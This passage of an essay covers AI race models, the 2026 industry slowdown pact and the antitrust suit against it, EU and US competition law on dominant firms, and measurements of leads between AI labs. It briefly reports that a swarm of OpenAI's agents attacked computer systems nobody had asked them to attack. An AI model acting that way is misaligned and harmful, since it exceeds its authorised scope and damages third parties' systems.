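The leader is secure only when its safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. To win at that point, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and it would do just as well by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it can choose complete safety. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which is how much more a team values its own success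 than a rival's.

More teams make a narrow lead more likely. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, every team knows the others' capabilities, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five.

The danger comes from both the size of the prize and the narrow gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the donations as much as its own success, the effective enmity is halved. A leader ahead by 0.1 can then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the follower has less to gain by overtaking.

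*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three labs racing from AI that can do the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses the best scientists in every field. Each lab gains by arriving first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the labs followed the common rule that was best for all three together, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

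The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan chose how eager the labs were to win so that the model would reproduce the scenario's speed. The results also depend on safety research making good use of the extra time. Even so, the model helps show which kinds of parity are dangerous. Labs race when they have a chance of breaking away from close rivals. If every lab had to publish its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, so they would stay level and slow down to the pace set by the common rule.

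### The dispute over slowing down

These models became topical in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought progress might have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

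On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make such risks worse, and proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress. This would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

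The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publicly supported the proposal the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

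Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses the first statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and the second as proof of intent. The complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

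According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs say they are paying the same monthly price for a product that will improve more slowly. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet visibly affected the products. By 3 October they had served all four companies, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is due on 23 December.

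Whatever the court decides, the suit reflects a real conflict between what subscribers pay for and what makes the industry safer. A subscriber suffers all the drawbacks of a worse chatbot but gets only a tiny part of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. There are also good reasons not to let companies decide among themselves how hard to compete. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

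A leader far ahead of its rivals would not have this problem. The plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between firms, and a single firm needs no agreement to slow down. It also wouldn't have to trust its rivals to keep their word. This seems to me the best practical argument for a wide lead.

### What a leader does with its slack

A lead gives a firm room to be careful without giving it a reason to be. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its whole lead for safety because it gives up only speed by doing so, and because a disaster would destroy everything it hopes to gain. A real leader has to pay for safety research, may underestimate the danger, and might survive a disaster that ruined other people.

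Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* how far a firm would develop a risky technology if it cared only about profit. Further development raises profits but may trigger a disaster that ends them permanently. A firm whose rival never got started keeps going as long as another month of development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If the month would raise profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm goes ahead, however much the disaster would harm the public.

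Rivals that are both still developing the technology go at least as far as the monopolist would, so competition does make things worse. But if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they may not go much further. The problem becomes serious when each finds out only after a long delay, because then neither may ever stop. If the technology could kill people outside the industry, even the monopolist may stop much too late.

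Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Firms run a risk only when they go beyond it. A firm in the lead may advance some distance past the threshold and then pause until the threshold or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level may hold each other to a safe pace if the risk to their profits is high enough, but they race if it is low. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

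Pacing is harder in this model if firms can hide their newest systems, because one firm can build a lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. In their model, each team chooses only once and can't reward a rival for holding back. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result probably applies better to them.

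Competition can also make firms safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several others that build competing products on it. The competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the others receive part of the benefit. Neither kind of company has much reason to prevent harm to outsiders, particularly when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

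Monopolies outside AI have failed to use their position to improve safety. Most homes in northern California get their electricity over the lines of a single company, Pacific Gas and Electric, whichever supplier they buy it from. In November 2018, a worn hook nearly a hundred years old broke on one of the company's power lines and started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Regulators limit what it can charge, so it was not as free as Thiel's Google, but no competitor was forcing it to neglect its lines.

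Amodei thinks a leader can use its position to improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. He says this works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the field. The approach depends on recruits having several good offers, so it would be much less effective if the leader were the only company worth joining.

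Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, it has used its slack much as Thiel would hope. But a different chief executive with the same lead could use that slack to raise profits or speed up development, and customers with no alternative could do little about it.

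## What competition law does about a firm that wins by being better

Customers with no alternative can still hope that a court will restrain the leader under competition law. The EU's definition of dominance comes close to describing a firm that the market no longer disciplines. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about bananas, the Court of Justice defined dominance as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition and act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), a case about vitamins, the Court used the same definition and held that a dominant firm can still face some competition.

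Judges can't observe independence directly, so they usually start with market share. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a firm that has held half the market or more for a sustained period is normally dominant, and one with less than 40 per cent normally isn't. The Commission makes exceptions below 40 per cent, for instance where customers depend on the firm or its rivals lack capacity. It also gives large shares less weight in fast-growing markets where products change quickly, because those shares may not last.

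Marsh Salt, with 90 per cent of sales, would face a strong presumption of dominance, and its lawyers would have to show that a rival with idle plant could replace it overnight. Keller has only 40 per cent, but an authority could still find it dominant because cancer hospitals depend on it, or could treat scanners that find small tumours as a separate market. The law therefore starts from market share but can take account of a firm's lead over its rivals. It classes a firm as either dominant or not, so a barely dominant firm has the same basic duties as one with no serious rival, although the Commission considers how much power a firm has when it judges the effects of its conduct.

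The rules on dominance can also apply to evenly matched firms. The Commission can treat several firms as collectively dominant if they keep prices up without an explicit agreement, because each knows that the others would respond to a price cut. Firms can do this more easily when their costs and products are similar, and the Commission adds that AI may help them monitor each other.

### Winning is lawful

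Neither the EU nor the United States forbids a firm from becoming dominant by being better. EU law does not protect rivals that lose business to the leader because they are less efficient or less attractive to customers. The American rule took longer to settle. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins", but his court still ruled against Alcoa. The company made more than 90 per cent of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States, and it had kept building capacity ahead of demand, so newcomers always found the market already supplied. The court treated this as exclusion, although customers might have seen it as good planning.

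Later courts were more lenient toward monopolists. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court said that a firm breaks the law if it wilfully acquires or keeps monopoly power, but not if it grows through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Trinko* (2004), the Court went further and described charging monopoly prices as an important part of the free-market system, because the prospect of such prices encourages firms to take risks and innovate. It also rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving poor service to rival telephone companies that needed its network.

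EU law is stricter about what a firm may do once it is dominant. The Court of Justice held in *Michelin* (1983) that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Such a firm may have to avoid contracts or discounts that its smaller rivals can use freely. *The Post Danmark II judgment* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls this negative view of dominant companies somewhat outdated, since competition can work well even in markets with some very large suppliers. That is true of Marsh Salt's market but less convincing for Keller's, where some customers can use only the largest supplier.

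### High prices

EU and American law differ most over a dominant firm that only charges high prices. The EU treaty expressly forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair prices, while American antitrust law has no such rule. After *Trinko*, an American customer who thinks a lawful monopolist is overcharging has no antitrust claim.

The European rule is hard to apply to a firm whose product is better. In *United Brands*, the Court said that a price is excessive if it has no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. It suggested first comparing the price with the cost of production, then asking whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The Commission had not worked out what United Brands' bananas cost to produce, so the Court rejected that part of its case.

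In the earlier example, the leader's product costs 20 to make and is worth 1,000 to a buyer, and the leader charges 920. The follower's product also costs 20 but is worth only 100. A buyer is 80 better off with either product if the follower sells at cost, so by that comparison 920 is a fair price, even though the leader's margin of 900 looks enormous. Whether the price is unfair depends on whether "economic value" means what the product is worth to the buyer, a definition that would justify almost any price buyers agree to pay.

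Authorities have mostly avoided the problem by choosing cases with no recent invention to reward. In 2021 the drug company Aspen agreed to cut its European prices for six cancer medicines by an average of about 73 per cent. The medicines had been off patent for some 50 years, and Aspen had raised their prices, often by several hundred per cent, at a time when many patients had no alternative. The European Commission restrained Aspen's prices directly, without waiting for a rival to bring them down. It would probably be much more reluctant to do the same to a company that had just spent billions developing a better product.

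### The as-efficient competitor test

Most dominance cases concern exclusion, meaning conduct that keeps rivals out or holds them back. Price cuts are hard to judge in these cases because the leader may be trying to ruin its rivals, or it may be competing as it should. To tell the difference, authorities use the as-efficient competitor test, in which they ask whether a hypothetical rival with the leader's costs could survive the leader's prices.

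Its simplest use is against predatory pricing. Suppose the leader's variable costs, such as materials, are 50 a unit and its total costs average 60 a unit. The Commission treats a price below 50 as predatory, because the leader loses money on every sale and presumably has no aim except to remove its competitors. It treats a price between 50 and 60 as predatory only if the price is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above 60 is never predatory, so the leader does nothing wrong by charging 65, even though a follower with costs of 70 will go out of business.

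Discounts are harder to assess. Suppose a customer needs 100 units a year, at a list price of 10 each. It must buy 80 of them from the leader, because no other product suits those uses, but it could buy the other 20 elsewhere. The leader offers 10 per cent off the whole order if the customer buys all 100 from it.

With the discount, the customer pays 900 for 100 units. If it buys 20 units elsewhere, it loses the discount and pays the leader 800 for the remaining 80. Buying the last 20 from the leader adds 100 to its bill, or 5 each, so a rival has to charge less than 5 to win them. The authority compares that 5 with the leader's cost of supplying each unit. If the leader's cost is 6, a rival with the same costs would lose money, so the discount fails the test. If the cost is 4, the discount passes.

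| Units the customer could buy elsewhere | Price a rival has to beat | If the leader's cost is 6 | If the leader's cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | passes | passes |
| 20 | 5 | fails | passes |
| 10 | 0 | fails | fails |

The table shows that a lead in product quality and a lead in cost have opposite effects on the test result. If the leader's product is so much better that customers can move only a few units elsewhere, an ordinary 10 per cent discount becomes impossible to match and fails the test. But if the leader's advantage is in cost, its prices can pass the test even when no actual rival could match them. A follower with a cost of 7 loses the 20 units in the second row whether or not the leader's discount is lawful.

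In practice the Commission uses two measures of cost. A discount fails if, to match it, a rival would have to charge less than the costs the leader could have avoided by not making those units. It passes if the rival's price would be above the full long-run cost of the product, including research. If the price falls between the two, the discount fails only if it is part of a plan against competitors. Even when a discount fails, the Commission still considers how dominant the firm is, how many customers the discount covers and how long it lasted.

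Testing prices against the leader's own costs lets the leader check them in advance, because it knows its own costs but can only guess its rivals'. The test also avoids punishing a firm for being efficient. But when no rival is as efficient as the leader, the competitor that the test is meant to protect doesn't exist.

In the earlier cost example, the leader has a cost of 50 and charges just under 60. An imaginary rival with the same cost could easily survive at that price, so the price passes the test. But the real follower, with a cost of 60, eventually closes. The leader has then lawfully removed its only restraint, and the price rises to 75.

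A court could try to save the follower by forbidding the leader to charge less than 61. The follower would then charge slightly less than 61 and take every customer, even though it spends 10 more than the leader to make each unit. Buyers would keep a surplus of about 760, compared with 312.5 once the follower has closed, but the higher-cost firm would make all the output and neither firm would have much reason to cut its costs. The court would also need to know the follower's costs and be right that it was about to close.

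### Post Danmark

The Court of Justice faced this difficulty in a case about Danish advertising mail. Post Danmark, the national postal company, had about 95 per cent of the market. It gave customers discounts of up to 16 per cent, depending on how much they posted in a year, and applied the final rate to the whole year's mail. A Danish court asked whether the authorities should have used the as-efficient competitor test before condemning the discounts.

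In October 2015 the Court of Justice answered that the test was "of no relevance", because the structure of the market made it practically impossible for an equally efficient competitor to emerge. *CJEU Post Danmark judgment*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, quotes the Court as adding that, behind high barriers to entry, even a less efficient competitor might increase the pressure on the dominant firm. The follower in the cost example puts this kind of pressure on the leader.

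The reasoning seems to suit any leader that is far ahead of its rivals, but Post Danmark's lead did not come only from being good at delivering mail. It had a legal monopoly on 70 per cent of the mail in the relevant market, and its rivals could not become as efficient while the law stopped them from carrying most of the letters. Swiss Economics (2019) adds that a postal company's extra costs fall as its duty to serve everyone becomes more extensive. A postal worker who already has to visit every house can deliver one more leaflet for almost nothing, and a test based on those costs would shield the company from competition.

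The case is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the discounts would probably have failed the test. Wolters Kluwer's *Post Danmark II*, a comment on the judgment, gives the calculation. The last step up the discount scale gave a customer an extra 2 per cent off all its mail. A rival that could win only about 5 per cent of that mail would have to take 40 per cent off its own price to compensate the customer for losing the 2 per cent, and another 14 per cent to match the discount the customer would still get from Post Danmark. Post Danmark's profit margin is unlikely to have been as large as this effective discount of 54 per cent. The only serious competitor, Bring Citymail, made heavy losses and left the market.

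So the Court did not have to choose between protecting a weaker rival and allowing a discount that an equally efficient one could have matched. Some economists worried that authorities would now apply the judgment to cases that did require that choice. Copenhagen Economics' *Daring to compete* argues that discarding the as-efficient-competitor test could significantly harm competition in the postal sector. If a dominant firm can no longer use its own costs to tell which discounts are lawful, it may decide not to offer them.

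### The Commission's new guidelines

The European Commission's Guidelines of 3 September 2026 replaced a 2009 document on its enforcement priorities. They keep the test as the usual method for judging prices, and a firm whose prices clearly pass will normally be safe. For other conduct, such as favouring its own products or restricting access to its platform, the Commission will compare prices and costs only in exceptional circumstances. It points out that costs are a poor measure of quality, choice or innovation. The Commission must still consider any comparison the firm submits.

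The most important passage for a firm with a large lead concerns cases where an equally efficient competitor could hardly emerge. The Commission gives three possible reasons for this: the leader's very large market share, high barriers to entry or expansion, or regulation. In *Post Danmark* all three were present, and the statutory monopoly had created much of the leader's advantage. But the Commission joins the reasons with "or", so it could apply the same reasoning to a firm with no legal monopoly whose rivals simply can't catch up. It then repeats that a less efficient competitor may be a genuine constraint on the leader's prices, quality and innovation.

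The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Court of Justice had moved in the same direction two months earlier. In July 2026 it upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google for its contracts with makers of Android phones, and held that it made no sense in that case to measure the contracts' effects against an equally efficient competitor. Google owed its position to network effects and its own contracts as well as to a good search engine, but it had no statutory monopoly, so its case is closer than *Post Danmark* to that of a leader that won by skill.

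Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission abandons measurement in the cases where benefits and harms are hardest to judge, and that its qualitative evidence may be no more than an official's intuition. The Commission needs to show only that conduct could exclude rivals, not that it did or that consumers were harmed. Abbott worries that successful firms will respond by withholding discounts or not building products that competitors might object to. He would make the test available whenever conduct can be quantified, and require the Commission to explain itself when it can't be.

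Abbott's demand for an explanation seems reasonable and would take little effort to meet. But using the test more wouldn't help in the case that matters most here, because however carefully the Commission measured the leader's costs, it would learn only what would happen to a rival that doesn't exist. It would do better to estimate how much the actual followers restrain the leader, and what buyers would lose by keeping them in business.

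### What the courts have achieved

Competition cases against technology companies take years. Of the three cases below that led to a remedy, the quickest took more than three and a half years from complaint to remedy, and appeals can take much longer.

| Case | Government sued | Ruling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000, upheld in part in June 2001 | November 2002 |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
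| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, in Meta's favour | none |

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers in the late 1990s. The company feared that programmers would write software for Netscape's web browser, which also worked on other operating systems, and that customers would then no longer need Windows. It used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape off people's computers. The trial judge ordered Microsoft to be broken up. The appeals court cancelled that order but upheld the main finding that the company had illegally protected its monopoly.

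The eventual remedy let computer makers promote rival software without punishment and required Microsoft to share technical information so that other companies' programs could work with Windows. It aimed to restore rivals' opportunities and did not limit the price of Windows. It came too late for Netscape, which had already lost most of its users. Supporters of the case believe it stopped Microsoft from using Windows to hold back the young Google. This is plausible but hard to test, since Microsoft might have failed to see the threat from Google in time even without the case.

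### Google's search monopoly

Google's case is more revealing because even its critics accept that it first won by being better. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) recalls how Google overtook AltaVista and Lycos with a superior search tool. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government against Google. The government's suit concerned the contracts that later made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers.

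The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is one side's account, but it draws heavily on the findings of the trial judge, Amit Mehta. Google's contracts covered about half of all American searches. They gave Google so much data on its users that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect what Google gathered in 13 months. A start-up called Neeva built its own search index and could answer 60 per cent of queries by itself, but it closed within four years, partly because it couldn't get its product in front of people. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, which gave Apple a good reason not to build its own search engine.

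Mehta also found that Google set its prices for text advertisements without considering what its competitors charged, and often raised them by 5 to 15 per cent at a time. This is strong, direct evidence that the market did not discipline Google. But under American law the price rises were not themselves illegal. Google broke the law by making the contracts, and Mehta treated the price rises as evidence of its monopoly and as one of the harms the contracts had done.

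The six-year remedy bans exclusive contracts. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-off copy of part of its search index, along with some of the data it collects from users. Mehta expected this to help rivals improve. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing would gain no market share from Google's data, which suggests that this part of the remedy may achieve little.

Another part of the remedy, which could matter more, requires Google to supply competitors with its search results and text advertisements for five years. A competitor may use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its queries in the first year and for a falling share after that. Rivals can therefore match Google's results for part of their traffic, which temporarily creates an alternative that customers of a firm far ahead would otherwise lack. The share falls each year because Mehta wanted competitors to develop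 their own search engines. If they can't, the alternative will disappear when the five years end.

Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He had found that the contracts contributed significantly to Google's monopoly but were not its only cause, and he followed a rule from the Microsoft litigation that a more drastic remedy requires a stronger causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. This rule protects even a firm that has broken the law, to the extent that its lead comes from being better.

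Mehta saw AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance, so he let those that plan to compete in search use the shared data and results, and he barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its own AI products. But he also let Google go on paying to be the default, one of its main advantages over them, as long as the deals aren't exclusive. He was more comfortable allowing these payments because AI companies had more money to compete with than the existing search engines did.

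Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, and that it won "fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Department of Justice replies that having the best product does not entitle a firm to tie up the main routes to customers.

The department and the states also want the appeals court to reconsider Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. He accepted that a ban could stimulate competition but decided against it, mainly because it might harm Apple and others that depend on the money. The states say that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October 2026 the two sides jointly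 asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the remedy.

The case over Google's advertising technology ended similarly. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised tools that websites use to sell advertising space, but in September 2026 she declined to break up the business. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* describes a long list of limits on how Google can favour itself over rival providers. These limits restrict Google more closely than a simple ban on exclusive contracts would, but they are still meant to give rivals a fair chance.

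### Meta and the moving market

The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It alleged that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and it wanted Meta to sell both. By the 2025 trial, people were using Meta's apps mostly to watch videos from strangers. Judge James Boasberg cited figures showing that posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram.

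Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly. He therefore ordered no remedy. Software that picks videos for each user, an older kind of AI than chatbots, contributed to this result by making Facebook and Instagram much more like TikTok, which made TikTok a closer substitute for them. The companies that now make chatbots had little to do with the ruling.

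The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has urged the appeals court not to revive the case. If Boasberg is right, competition returned before the court could act, much as Schumpeter would have predicted. But his ruling was about 2025, and it does not show how Instagram or Facebook would have treated users if Instagram had been an independent rival for the previous decade.

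### Inquiries into AI markets

Competition authorities began looking at AI companies early, though mostly at their dealings with larger firms. In January 2024 the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors sensitive information. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

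Regulators later began to investigate whether companies are using their power in older markets to get ahead in AI. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles for its AI answers on unfair terms, since a publisher that refuses may lose its place in ordinary search results. The same month, it began to investigate Meta for barring rival chatbots from WhatsApp while keeping its own assistant there. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban without waiting for a final decision.

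Britain has gone further towards direct regulation. In October 2025 its competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This lets the authority set rules for how Google behaves without first proving that Google has abused its position. The designation covers the AI answers on Google's search pages but not its separate Gemini assistant.

In each of these cases, the authorities are concerned about a large company's control of something an AI developer needs, such as computing power, articles or a way to reach users. None of the cases is about a company whose AI is simply much better than everyone else's. If such a company charged high prices and let its service decline, but signed no exclusive contracts, its customers would have no claim under American antitrust law. European customers could argue that its prices or terms were unfair, but they would have to persuade a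 court that the product was worth less than people were paying for it, even though no other product was as good.

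## How large leads in AI are, and whether one could become permanent

No AI company was far ahead of all its rivals at the end of 2026. The top companies' best models were so close that the leader varied by month and by task.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Its lead over the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was equal to several months of progress at the usual rate. But six days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

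OpenAI could hardly have trained a new model in that time, so it was presumably close behind when Fable 5.2 came out. Release dates can make a company look months ahead when its real lead is much smaller.

The ranking of models also changes with the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 points in software engineering, behind the older Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. A software company and a law firm might therefore disagree about which model leads, much as cancer hospitals and fracture clinics would disagree about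 Keller's scanner.

The leading company has also changed over the years. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist plotted the index separately for each company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, which put it ahead for a while. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, and the company caught up.

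This evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are near parity. If either let its best model get noticeably worse, most customers could switch to the other's and lose little. Hong also tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. For work like that, the next-best option may still be a person, which would limit what a company could charge even if it were the only one selling AI.

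### Models that anyone can download

Customers can also turn to open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

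The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that, because a published model does not improve by itself. Raschka's other examples, going back to 2024, were between 71 and 175 days behind at release, with no obvious trend.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar gap for September. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla also compared models by the length of the tasks they could handle, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models could manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months before open ones could, but either kind would do for shorter tasks. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades, so it has some interest in this conclusion,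 but the lag it reports is slightly longer than Raschka's.

If a follower goes out of business, the leader is free to raise its price. Open weights partly solve this problem, because customers still have the model if its developer goes bankrupt. Many companies can also host the same model, so they compete on price much as the two identical firms in the Bertrand model do.

They need a lot of computing power to do this, since a follower with little capacity hardly limits the leader's price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

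A released open model protects buyers only up to its own level of capability, so this protection would stop growing if open developers stopped releasing new models. They might stop even if they were succeeding, because they decided that a very capable model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

### Prices and switching

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. This decline is weaker evidence of market discipline than it seems, because even a firm without rivals cuts its price when its costs fall far enough, as in the earlier cost example.

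The price of the best model is a better guide to the size of a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 was considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged less for a better product just as it was setting a record. This makes sense if Anthropic expected OpenAI to respond within days, though the new model may also have been cheaper to run.

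Rivals discipline a company only if customers are willing to move. The economist Andrey Fradkin studied this in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one account. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some took their users mainly from existing models, while others attracted new use. Many applications used several models at once, which economists call multihoming. An application that already sends some of its work to a second company can easily move the rest there.

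Mert Demirer, Fradkin and two co-authors added data from Microsoft's cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The most popular models changed often, and none was the first choice for every use. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of comparable ability, yet closed models kept many customers.

In a preliminary estimate, Demirer and his co-authors also found that a 1 per cent price cut raised use by only slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. If buyers saw the models as identical, a small cut would win nearly all of them. Customers evidently care about differences that a general test score doesn't measure, such as how reliably a model follows instructions or whether they trust its maker with their data. They may also put off switching when it would save them only a little. So a company could raise its price somewhat without immediately losing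 many customers, even if it had close rivals.

OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, since they chose a service that makes switching simple. A company whose staff have built their daily procedures around one assistant would have more to redo if it switched. Both studies also cover 2025, when models did shorter tasks. An agent that has spent months learning how a company operates may be much harder to replace than a chatbot that answers single questions, unless the company can transfer what it has learned to a new agent.

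### What the public scores leave out

All these comparisons cover publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Raschka points out that these companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. Public scores could be equal even if one company had an unreleased model six months ahead of anything on sale and another had nothing better than what it sells.

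Even public models are becoming harder to compare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A hidden lead matters little to a customer choosing a chatbot today, because the customer can compare only the products on offer. But a company can use its unreleased model to do research, so a hidden lead may affect how quickly its public lead grows. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the hidden leads are, and each company probably knows only about its own unreleased models.

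### Concentration or a commodity

A market in which two companies are level today may eventually support only one of them. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra describe competition between the leading developers as fierce but identify several forces that could reduce their number. Training a model is very expensive, while serving another customer costs comparatively little, which gives large developers economies of scale. One general model can also do work that used to need many separate programs, so a large developer can spread its costs over many industries.

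They also point to scarce inputs, especially advanced chips, data and skilled researchers. Developers that belong to or work closely with a large cloud company may get these inputs more easily. A developer with many users can learn from their behaviour, and a lead gained this way could tip the market towards one company.

The number of companies that can survive depends largely on whether revenue keeps pace with costs. Suppose that customers pay the industry $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and that each company must spend $30 billion a year to keep up with the best. At most three companies can cover this. If the cost of keeping up doubles and the $100 billion stays the same, only one can. If both double, three still can. Training costs have risen enormously, but more than one developer remains because revenue has also grown and investors have been willing to fund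 losses.

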